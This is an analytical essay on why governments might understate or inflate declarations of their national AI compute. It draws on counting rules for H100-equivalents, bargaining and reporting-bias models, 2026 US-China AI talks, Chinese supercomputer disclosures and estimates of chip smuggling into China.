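# Why states might understate or inflate their declared AI compute

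## What a national compute declaration is and how it can be wrong

A compute declaration is a government's formal statement to other governments of the AI compute in its country or under its control. Compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. Training is the long calculation that turns data into a model, and running is using the model to answer questions. Most of the chips are graphics processors or similar chips that do many simple multiplications at once, and their owners install them by the thousand in data centres.

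Governments already declare things such as troops, tanks and chemical weapons, but no known agreement requires them to declare AI chips. If one did, officials would have reasons to understate the number, since a large one may alarm rivals, attract export-control officials or exceed a treaty limit. They would also have reasons to overstate it, since a large number may deter rivals, bring prestige or draw investors. Predicting the direction of the error requires a correct number to compare the declaration with, and that number is harder to determine than it sounds.

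### Why count chips

AI also depends on data, algorithms and the people who write them, but these are very hard for an outsider to count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, explains why chips are different. Developers need huge amounts of compute to train the most capable models, and the board estimates that this amount has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. Large data centres are physical objects that outsiders can find. Engineers can measure chips, and nobody can copy a chip like a file. Few companies have enough chips to matter, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

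Most of these reasons show that compute is easy to check, but they are much weaker evidence that it measures what a country can do. Two countries with identical chip stocks may differ greatly in capability if one has better researchers, has connected its chips at a single site instead of scattering them over fifty, or uses them for training instead of serving customers. Only the board's point about training needs links chips to capability, and it supports treating the chip stock as closer to a ceiling on capability than a measurement of it. A country with few chips is unlikely to train a leading model on its own soil, but a country with many won't necessarily train one.

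### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them means little. The usual remedy is to express a stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, introduced the H100 in 2022, and analysts have kept it as a yardstick although newer chips have overtaken it. For each type of chip, one divides its speed by the speed of an H100, multiplies by the number of chips of that type, and adds up the results:

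H100-equivalents = Σ (number of chips of type *i*) × (speed of type *i* ÷ speed of an H100)

A chip's speed depends on its number format, which is the length of the numbers it calculates with, such as 16 binary digits (bits), 8 or 4. Chips process shorter numbers faster but less precisely. An H100 performs about a thousand trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit ones. Some newer chips also have circuits for 4-bit numbers, which the H100 lacks. A new chip that is twice as fast as an H100 in 16-bit work can therefore be four times as fast when each chip uses the shortest format it supports. Which ratio to use depends on the activity the declaration is meant to capture, because training has traditionally needed the longer formats, while finished models often run well on the shorter ones.

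Speed is also an incomplete measure of compute. The board lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as possible measures, and these can give different results. Nvidia's H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but considerably more memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent even though it runs large models better. This matters in practice because the H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under US licence, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

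### One country, several honest totals

Take an invented country, Lindmark, with the following chips.

| Chips | Number | Speed against an H100, 16-bit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s that Lindmark companies own; 10,000 of them sit in racks without power | 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 |
| Newer chips in Lindmark that a foreign company owns and uses for customers elsewhere | 20,000 | 2 | 40,000 |
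| Older chips that Lindmark companies own | 50,000 | 0.3 | 15,000 |
| H100s in a neighbouring country that Lindmark companies rent | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Suppose too that when every chip uses its shortest number format, the newer chips are four times as fast as an H100 and the older ones are still 0.3 times as fast. Even if Lindmark's officials know all of this exactly and want to tell the truth, their total depends on the rule used to count the chips.

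| Counting rule | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Everything installed on Lindmark's soil, 16-bit | 95,000 |
| The same, leaving out chips without power | 85,000 |
| Everything on its soil, leaving out older chips | 80,000 |
| Everything on its soil, shortest format | 135,000 |
| Only what Lindmark companies own | 55,000 |
| What Lindmark companies own or rent, at home or abroad | 65,000 |
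| Narrowest mixture: powered, recent and owned by Lindmark companies, 16-bit | 30,000 |
| Widest mixture: everything on its soil plus the rented chips, shortest format | 145,000 |

The widest total is almost five times the narrowest, and nobody has lied.

Installed compute means chips that are physically in place, and usable compute means the part of them that is powered, connected and working. The 10,000 dark H100s cannot train anything today, so there is good reason to leave them out of a figure about present capability. But they may be running by next year, so a worried neighbour has good reason to want them counted. The UN board's list of what a verification system might track includes the number of AI chips "in use", and a treaty drafter who borrowed that phrase would be choosing usable compute, perhaps without noticing.

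Older chips are more of an administrative problem than a strategic one. In Lindmark they make up 45% of the chips on national soil but only 16% of the compute. An official with a deadline might reasonably skip them, but that would lower the declared total by 15,000, more than the entire stock rented abroad.

Hosted compute, meaning chips located in one country that users in another own or rent, causes the most confusion because it can distort two declarations at once. If Lindmark counts by territory and the foreign company's government counts by ownership, the same 40,000 H100-equivalents appear in both totals. If Lindmark counts by ownership and the other government by territory, they appear in neither. The board also warns that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction to escape checks that depend on the location of chips or on tracing shipments. The US government appears to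 treat rented chips as part of China's access to compute. On 16 November 2026, AsiaOne reports, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions to cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Without an agreed rule, China and the host country could each defensibly include those chips in its declaration or leave them out.

### Mistakes and lies

Companies own most AI chips, so a government preparing a declaration has to add up reports from cloud providers, AI developers, universities and its own agencies. The UN board notes that the EU, the US and China already have rules or initiatives under which developers report on the capacities of their AI systems, but these fall far short of a census of chips. A census would contain ordinary errors. Operators would report as of different dates, owners and tenants would both list the same machines, and some operators would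 forget to remove broken ones. Smuggled chips would go unreported. Provinces and firms might also have reasons to inflate their figures, and if the national government believed them, it would declare a false total in good faith.

A state under-declares when it deliberately declares less compute than it has, and over-declares when it deliberately declares more than it has or can use. Suppose Lindmark has agreed to report all the compute installed on its soil in 16-bit terms, and the correct figure is 95,000. If it reports 85,000 because its officials took "installed" to mean "working", the error comes from a definition. If it reports 88,000 because one operator never returned the form, the error comes from ignorance. Neither is under-declaration, because neither is deliberate. If it reports 55,000, knowing that the foreign company's data centre belongs in the total, it has under-declared.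 If it reports 120,000 by deliberately counting chips it has ordered but not received, it has over-declared.

A rival that sees only a declared total of 85,000 chips cannot tell whether the state used an honest counting rule or lied by leaving out a secret site with 10,000 chips. A large error doesn't prove bad faith either, because the totals produced by honest counting rules in Lindmark differ by more than most governments would dare to misstate.

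A declaration can also mislead without being false. Suppose no agreement fixes the rule for counting compute, and Lindmark's ministers quote 145,000 to investors and 30,000 to arms controllers. Each figure is true under some counting rule. If the ministers state the rule each time, a careful reader can convert one figure into the other, and no harm is done. If they omit it, the figures are almost useless as declarations, because they mislead listeners as much as false ones would, and the ministers can deny any deception.

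### What governments have agreed so far

Early proposals for AI diplomacy did not include chip totals. In 2023, OpenAI's geopolitics team and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a workshop on confidence-building measures, which are steps, often voluntary, that states take to reduce mistrust without limiting their forces. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), list crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published model documentation, watermarks and other marks of where content came from, joint exercises to probe systems for weaknesses, and shared datasets and evaluations. They do not list declarations of compute, although the participants knew the precedents and cite the data exchanges under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe.

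A likely reason for the gap is that states, as Shoker and colleagues observe, are often reluctant to join security agreements that require too much transparency about national capabilities. The workshop got around this by sharing work on safety and keeping work on performance private. A chip total can't be divided this way, because it measures only capability. The UN board likewise warns that even basic facts such as location or compute capacity could give away other sensitive information, so its reporting proposal covers large training runs. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would check that notice before granting access. A government would then learn a good deal about who is training what, but little about the national stock of compute.

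The 2026 talks between the United States and China have followed the cautious end of the 2023 list. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York in September, in talks that excluded chip export controls. Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. She also quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser,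 who warned that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

The US broadcaster VOA (2026) reported that the channel was still not working by mid-November and that senior officials were passing warnings to each other directly. Bessent had said the two sides would use the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and how to share methods of testing advanced systems.

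The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added less than that. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account does not mention that pledge, and neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted. Trump said at the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence',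 Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

These public accounts don't include compute totals. As of late November 2026, no known agreement, between these two governments or any others, requires a state to declare its compute to another state. The closest thing is a register of chip clusters in a draft treaty. Secret exchanges are possible, and a requirement in some technical arrangement could have gone unnoticed, but a binding obligation on such a contentious subject would be hard to keep secret for long.

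There is therefore no record of how governments fill in such a form. The evidence is indirect and comes from arms declarations, production quotas and the way governments already talk about their chips. It leaves room for three views. The first is that governments will mostly under-declare, because a large total brings alarm, tighter export controls and pressure to accept limits. The second is that they will over-declare, because a large total deters, impresses and attracts money. The third is that the direction depends on what other governments do with the figure. The same government will understate its total when a treaty caps compute and inflate it when the total is to serve as a baseline, the starting figure for a later cut or quota.

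## When a government gains by looking weaker or stronger

All three views assume that a government can gain by giving a false figure. The theory behind that assumption comes from the study of war. War costs both sides, so two rational governments should prefer any settlement that gives each at least what it could expect from fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fail to reach one. In his example, two players divide $100, and either can force a fight that costs each $20 and gives the winner everything. If both know the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If each is sure it would win, each expects $80, and no split can satisfy both.

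Two rival governments would gain by agreeing on who is stronger, but each has private information about its own strength and reasons to misrepresent it. According to Fearon, a government may exaggerate its ability or willingness to fight to deter challenges or win concessions. It may also conceal its strength if openness would make it vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack, or hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. A national chip total is the same sort of private information, at least where rivals adjust their behaviour to it.

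### Why a bare number persuades nobody

Suppose state A is deciding how much disputed territory to seize, and state B can first announce anything it likes without penalty. If A seized less whenever B claimed to be strong, B would claim to be strong whether or not it was, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proves that A will seize the same amount whatever B announces, unless A chooses among amounts at random. The same reasoning applies to a compute declaration that nobody can check and that a government can falsify without penalty. If rivals relaxed whenever a government declared a low total, every government that wanted them to relax would declare one.

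Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan's estimate was better because it had superior intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Japan was also willing to compromise, so it might have gained by correcting the Russian view. But the Russians had no reason to believe a mere claim, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A government could share a chip total at less risk, since it reveals less than a war plan, but a rival would have just as little reason to believe it.

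A claim of strength becomes believable when a state backs it with an action that would be too burdensome for a weaker state. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances. The nearest equivalent in AI is building a large data centre in plain sight, although a data centre without chips looks much like a full one from outside.

Claims that are as easy to make when false as when true can sometimes still be informative. Fearon notes that states may protect a reputation for honesty if they deal with each other often enough. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) showed that such claims can greatly change what two states believe about each other when they bargain over two issues at once. That result concerns resolve, meaning how far a state will go to get its way, so it gives only weak grounds for trusting an unchecked count of chips.

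### Strength that is worth hiding

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) explains why a strong state may act weak even in a negotiation, where showing strength should be an advantage. It begins with China's entry into the Korean War. In late November 1950 the American command estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops, but China had actually moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea along mountain roads. They hid by day, and units that had to march in daylight stood still when an aircraft appeared. The UN offensive of 24 November ran into them and collapsed. If China wanted to deter the Americans, as Slantchev believes, showing the troops would have helped, but it would also have exposed them to American air power.

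His model contains a state that knows whether it is weak or strong and a rival that doesn't. The state makes a demand, and the rival either accepts it or fights. If it fights, it can first pay to arm, which is worth the price only against a strong opponent. The rival therefore arms only if it thinks the chance that the state is strong exceeds some threshold, *q*. A strong state can make a large demand, which reveals its strength and gets good terms if the rival accepts, but carries a high risk of war against a prepared enemy. It can also make the modest demand that a weak state would make, and accept worse terms in return for an unprepared enemy if war comes. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, it sometimes does one and sometimes the other. It feigns weakness with probability

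*f* = (1 − *p*)*q* ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*)]

where *p*, which must be above *q*, is the chance of strength that the rival assumed at the start. For example, take 100 such states, 60 of them strong, and let *q* be one third. If 20 of the strong states act weak, the modest demands come from those 20 and the 40 weak states. Any one of these states then has exactly a one-in-three chance of being strong, so the rival doesn't arm. One strong state in three can feign weakness in this way. If 80 of the 100 states were strong, only 10 could, which is one in eight. A rival that already suspects strength is harder to fool, so under-declaration should work best for a country that others don't yet believe has much compute.

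Slantchev argues that the mechanism applies wherever a threat may provoke a response that weakens it. It applies only loosely to compute declarations, which are not threats and may be made when there is no prospect of war. But governments face a similar trade-off, since declaring a large total may get them more respect in negotiations and also prompt others to restrict their chip supply or build up their own compute.

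How much a government loses by being open also depends on what a rival can do with the information. In the 1960s the United States found ways to track Soviet missile submarines and kept them secret, because the Soviet Union could respond by making its submarines quieter. According to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), a spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability. A capability like this can't deter anyone while it is secret, but it may stop working once it is known. According to *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020), a state is more likely to reveal a capability when it could potentially duplicate it, and when its adversary might not be able to counter it.

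Their earlier essay gives a case at each extreme. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly had a programme for disrupting Soviet command systems, but did not hint at it because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, Washington revealed that it had intercepted the radio traffic of Soviet air defences. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

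Most chips work just as well after a rival has counted them, and a country that can make more or buy them legally can replace any it loses. But if the exporting country learns of smuggled chips, it can close the route, and the buyer may not find another. A government that reasoned this way would declare the chips it bought openly and leave out the smuggled ones.

### Both motives in one figure

A government can also have reasons to look strong and weak at the same time. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, points out that states in long competitions try to impress their own citizens, allies and enemies all at once. Appearance can count for more than performance, as in an example Holmes borrows from the strategist Edward Luttwak. Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennas on deck, in plain view, while American ships stored their missiles inside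 the hull and looked worse, although they were better. Holmes adds that a navy can show what it is able to do and still keep the technical details secret. Similarly, a government that publishes only a chip total reveals the size of its stock but can still hide where the chips are and what they do. It can't, however, show investors a large total and export-control officials a small one if both read the same declaration.

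Economists have studied the same conflict in contracts. Lewis and Sappington (1989), in *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*, analysed an agent, such as a contractor, that may be tempted to overstate or understate its private information, depending on what that information is. A contractor with low costs would like its costs to seem high, because the client would then pay more for the work. But if low-cost contractors get better offers from other clients, it would also like its costs to seem low, because the client would have to match those offers to keep it. A government negotiating AI limits has a similar problem. Others may see no need to restrict it if it seems to have little compute, but it can threaten more credibly to walk away if it seems to have a lot.

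### A simple model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. It is in the spirit of "Reporting Bias" (2000), in which the accounting scholars Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia analysed company managers who misreport earnings. Let *m* be the declared figure minus the true one, so that *m* is negative for under-declaration and positive for over-declaration. Let *a* be the government's net gain from each extra unit of compute that it appears to have, and let *k* measure the cost of getting caught. The government chooses *m* to maximise

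*a* · *m* − (*k*/2) · *m*²

Because the cost grows with the square of the misstatement, a lie twice as large costs four times as much. This is a reasonable first guess, since a small discrepancy can pass for a clerical error and a large one can't. The government keeps enlarging the lie until the next bit of it would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at

*m*\* = *a* ÷ *k*

The sign of *m*\* depends only on *a*, so a government's motives determine whether it understates or inflates its compute. The size of the lie also depends on *a*, but *k* limits it.

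Suppose a country has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, counted in units of 100,000. For each extra unit it appears to have, the government gains 4 points from deterrence, prestige and investment and loses 10 from alarm, export controls and pressure to accept limits. The net gain per unit, *a*, is −6. If *k* is 3, then *m*\* is −2, and the government declares 800,000.

| Declared total | *m* | Gain from looking weaker | Cost of getting caught | Net gain |
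|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 900,000 | −1 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 800,000 | −2 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 700,000 | −3 | 18 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| 600,000 | −4 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

If the motives are reversed, looking stronger gains the government 10 points per unit and loses it 4, so the net gain, *a*, becomes +6. If *k* is 6, then *m*\* is +1, and the government declares 1,100,000.

The illustration uses a higher *k* for invented chips than for hidden ones. A rival can ask to see declared chips, and a government can't show chips it doesn't have, but nobody can ask to see a site they don't know about. How far this holds depends on what satellites, spies and inspectors can find. If it holds, the errors won't cancel out. If half of all governments want to look stronger and half want to look weaker, equally strongly, each government in the first half adds 100,000 chips and each in the second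 removes 200,000, so the average declaration is 50,000 too low.

In the extreme case, a government can lie in only one direction. *Unidirectional incentive compatibility* (Krähmer and Strausz, 2024) analyses this situation for agents in general. If inspectors demanded to see every declared chip, *k* would be practically infinite for invented chips. A government that wanted to look strong would then declare the truth, while one that wanted to look weak could still leave chips out.

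### When rivals know the motive

Rivals that know *a* and *k* can work out *m*\* for themselves. When they see 800,000, they add 200,000 and arrive at the truth.

The government has to lie even though nobody believes the lie. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides on company reporting, explains why, using a manager who wants a high share price. Investors expect the manager to inflate earnings by a certain amount, so they subtract that amount. If the manager reported the truth, investors would still subtract it, and the company would look worse than it is. In the compute example, if a government honestly declared 1,000,000, its rivals would add the usual 200,000 and credit it with 1,200,000. The government would lose 12 points by being overestimated by two units but only 6 by lying as expected, so it lies.

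A government in this position would be better off if it couldn't lie, because its rivals would still hold the same correct belief and it would save the 6 points.

### When rivals don't know the motive

Rivals that can't tell whether a government wants to look weak or strong don't know which way to correct its figure. Suppose a government declares a stock of 800,000, and rivals know only that it is one of the two kinds above. The true stock is 1,000,000 if the government wants to look weak and 700,000 if it wants to look strong. If rivals think both equally likely, their best estimate is 850,000, which is off by 150,000 in either case.

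Fischer and Verrecchia's model treats this uncertainty more generally. The market doesn't know how much the manager gains from a higher share price, and the gain may even be negative. Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, sets out the solution. The market moves its estimate by only a fraction, β, of any surprise in the report. In the simpler version that Jiang uses, where the manager knows the company's value exactly,

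β = *s*² ÷ [*s*² + (β/*k*)² · *u*²]

where *s* is the market's uncertainty about the company's value and *u* its uncertainty about the manager's motive, both as standard deviations. The fraction appears on both sides because each party reacts to the other. The more the market trusts the report, the more the manager gains by bending it, and the more the manager bends it, the less the market should trust it.

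Suppose rivals expect a stock of 1,000,000 chips with a standard deviation of 200,000, so *s* is 2. Suppose also that *a* averages zero across governments with a standard deviation of 6, and that *k* is 3 in both directions. Then β is about 0.68. A government with *a* = −6 now hides only about 136,000 chips, because each hidden chip moves its rivals' estimate less than before. It declares about 864,000, and its rivals estimate about 907,000, which is 93,000 too low. An honest government with 864,000 would get the same estimate, which would be 43,000 too high. Uncertainty about motives therefore makes lies smaller and more effective, and honest figures less believable.

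Nguyen finds that managers gain, on average, from being able to bias a report if the market's uncertainty about their motive is larger than the average motive. A government whose motives are hard to guess therefore stands to lose from inspections, while one that everybody expects to under-declare may gain from them.

The model also predicts that people trust a report more when they know why its author might distort it. Jiang cites a study by Ferri and colleagues (2018) that confirmed this for company earnings, using the executive pay disclosures that began in 2006. A compute declaration might likewise be more useful if it came with an explanation of what the government stood to gain or lose from it.

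### What the model leaves out

The most doubtful simplification is that *a* stays the same whatever the true stock is. In Lewis and Sappington's analysis, whether the agent is tempted to overstate or understate depends on what it privately knows. Something similar could happen with chips, since a country with very few might want to look like a serious AI power, while one with very many might want to avoid attention. Suppose that governments with less than 600,000 H100-equivalents want to look stronger, those with more want to look weaker, and each misstates its total by half its distance from 600,000. A country with 200,000 then declares 400,000, and one with 1,000,000 declares 800,000. The declarations are closer together than the real stocks, so the leading country's lead looks smaller than it is. If the motives were twice as strong, every government would declare 600,000, and nobody could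 infer the real stocks from the declarations.

The model also lets a government declare any number it likes. In Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, senders almost always exaggerate, and some of those at the top make the same highest claim, so listeners can't tell them apart. Some governments that want to look weak would likewise make the same lowest claim. If satellites have already found sites with 900,000 H100-equivalents, the government in the first example can't plausibly declare 800,000, so it declares 900,000. With the same *a* and *k*, so would any government with a true stock between 900,000 and 1,100,000. Rivals therefore learn very little from a declaration that exactly matches what they can already see.

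The formula also has no fixed penalty for lying, so every government with a motive lies at least a little, because the first few false chips carry almost no penalty. If any proven lie, however small, caused a scandal that took away 4 points, the government that gains 6 by hiding chips would still do it, and the one that gains 3 by inventing them would tell the truth. Vague counting rules encourage lying. Under such rules, the invented country of Lindmark could arrive at several honest totals, which lowers its *k* because it can present a lie as a different way of counting. *Imperfect Accounting and Reporting Bias*, a successor to *Reporting Bias*, adds honest errors to the model because they affect how well a market can detect fraud.

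Finally, the model covers only one declaration by one government, while real declarations would probably be annual. A government that hid 200,000 H100-equivalents last year would have to hide them again this year, along with any new ones, or explain where they came from. The model also takes the rivals' reaction as given, whereas formal models of technology races let each side's effort respond to the other's.

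## The case for expecting under-declaration

Foreign rivals can do more damage than any other reader of a compute declaration. They can cut off a country's chip supply, press it to accept limits or, in a war, bomb its data centres. Investors and allies would like to see a large total, but a government can impress them by other means. On this view, most governments lose more than they gain from each extra chip they appear to have, so their declared totals will usually be too low.

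### A large total alarms rivals

Suppose a rival expects Lindmark, the invented country, to have 200,000 H100-equivalents, and Lindmark declares 500,000. The rival's analysts conclude that Lindmark could soon train models that they had thought were years away. Its ministers can respond by buying more chips for their own country or by stopping Lindmark from getting more. Cutting off supply would do little harm to a country that makes its own chips, but an importer's stock could stop growing within months. Rivals may not always react like this, but the fear that they will is enough to give officials a reason to under-declare.

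This argument therefore applies best to governments that buy chips from the rival they would alarm, and China is the obvious case. Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI.

Operators of Chinese supercomputers have already had to choose between publishing their machines' performance and withholding it. Since 1993 the TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers from test results that operators submit voluntarily. Chinese machines came first in 11 of the 20 rankings from 2010 to 2019, according to *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'* (2024), an editorial in the Communist Party tabloid Global Times. In April 2021 the US Commerce Department put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, its export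 blacklist, and added 13 more Chinese organisations in October 2023.

By mid-2022, China's research institutions had stopped submitting results to the TOP500 list. An unnamed Chinese scientist involved in the work blamed "trade frictions" with the United States, according to South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. China still had 173 machines on the list at that point, more than any other country. That number fell to 134 in June 2023 and 63 in November 2024, according to DatacenterDynamics, and to 18 in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

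The fastest machines probably existed anyway. After visiting a supercomputing workshop in Beijing in 2023, Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, said that three Chinese exascale machines, each able to make at least a quintillion calculations a second, might already be running. According to Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, he speculated that owning the world's fastest computer might "cause the US to take actions against China" and further restrict its access to technology.

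China's official list of its top 100 supercomputers has the same gap. The machines on the 2024 list had a combined speed of 1.406 exaflops (quintillions of calculations a second), according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. If Dongarra is right, three missing machines would add at least 3 exaflops, more than tripling the total. The list is the nearest thing to a national compute total that is too low, but it would count as under-declaration only if its compilers claimed it was complete.

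In this case public institutions withheld the information. The Ministry of Science and Technology supervises supercomputing research, so it almost certainly knew, though it did not answer the newspaper's questions. Global Times described a motive when it wrote that companies that perform well on the TOP500 "risk being blacklisted by the US". As a party newspaper, it has its own reasons to blame Washington, and the US government cited military use, not rank, to justify the blacklisting. But if Chinese operators believe that a high rank risks blacklisting, they have a motive to withhold results even if they are wrong.

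Staying off a voluntary list is a much smaller step than signing a false declaration, and some operators stay off it without fearing sanctions. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) noted that most American cloud companies don't submit their machines either. Chinese institutions stand out because they used to take part and stopped after the sanctions began.

China returned to the top of the list in June 2026, when LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that had never been listed, took first place. It was still first in November. LineShine runs on processors that China designed itself and contains no advanced AI chips. The United States doesn't sell those processors, so it can't cut off their sale to China. Green and Long would expect a state to reveal this sort of capability, one that the adversary may be unable to counter. The exascale machines that Dongarra described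 would also rank in the top ten, but LineShine is still the only Chinese machine there.

The supercomputer record therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about alarm. Operators hid machines when they thought publicity would cut off their access to foreign technology, and disclosed one when it wouldn't. The size of China's AI chip stock probably wouldn't alarm anyone in Washington either. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. An accurate Chinese total would cause more trouble by raising the question of where the chips came from.

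### A true total exposes smuggled chips

American officials know roughly how many AI chips their companies have legally sold to China, and analysts can estimate how many China makes. If China declared an honest total, anyone could subtract those two numbers from it to estimate how many chips China had obtained some other way.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Its other figures imply that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million legally or from its own factories. Declaring the full total of about 1.9 million would have shown Washington that export controls had missed a third of the stock. A breakdown by chip type would be even more revealing. An H200 in a Chinese data centre may be legal, because the United States has offered licences since January 2026.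 IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that these could cover up to a million chips. The faster B200 is still above the limit.

The 660,000 figure is very uncertain. Epoch gives a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million, a range it reaches in two ways.

Some chips leave the legal trade outside China. Epoch collected accusations from indictments and news reports covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost nine tenths of them from two cases. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company, although the indictment traces only $510 million worth to China. In the second, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch treats the other 50,000 as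 possibly smuggled. Megaspeed says it complies with all export rules, according to Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*.

Epoch then lowers the total for accusations that may be false and raises it for smuggling that nobody noticed. The second correction matters more, and it is largely a guess. Epoch assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. It bases this partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about a quarter) and corporate fraud (about a third). This method gives a median of about 530,000.

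The other method starts with the dealers who sell smuggled chips inside China. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. The median estimate is about 700,000.

The two results are close, but that is weaker confirmation than it seems. Some of the same chips probably appear in both, and the dealer method closely follows an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk put the total by the end of 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, but it too started from the CNAS figure. Public estimates of smuggling therefore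 agree partly because they share sources.

This uncertainty makes under-declaration easier. If the true total was 1.9 million, China could have declared 1.5 million without contradicting Epoch's range. Washington may know more than the public does, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expressed the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate. Such an estimate would make under-declaration less likely to work because, in Slantchev's terms, a rival that already suspects the truth is harder to fool.

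### Who hides the chips, and what Beijing knows

Smugglers and trading companies do most of this hiding, and they hide from American inspectors. *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (News, 2026) describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummy ones, so that the real ones could go to China unnoticed.

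Epoch AI points out that selling restricted chips inside China is legal, so sellers of smuggled chips have less reason to hide from the Chinese government. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Trade statistics can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. But if Epoch is right, the Chinese records were more accurate.

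Some of the buyers were also close to the state. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records for purchases by universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. It found purchases of at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. That is a tiny fraction of 660,000 chips, but the search covered only about six months and counted only chips that the records named.

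Parts of the Chinese state therefore had the information, but that doesn't mean anyone in Beijing had added it up. If nobody had, a declared total that left out the smuggled chips would be an honest error. Ordering a census might not solve the problem, because a company that admitted to having restricted chips would risk being put on the American blacklist. If companies hid the chips, the government's own figure would be too low.

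The dispute over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shows how a single firm could cause a state to under-declare its compute by mistake. DeepSeek said in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip designed to comply with the US export rules of the time. A document from Republican Senator Tom Cotton's office cites a February 2026 Reuters report in which a US official said that DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's best chip despite the US ban. Both statements could be true, since they may concern different models. Each side has an interest in its version. DeepSeek wants to avoid sanctions, and Cotton is promoting a bill that would require restricted chips to report their location. If the official is right, DeepSeek concealed its use of the chips, but the accusation leaves open whether Beijing knew.

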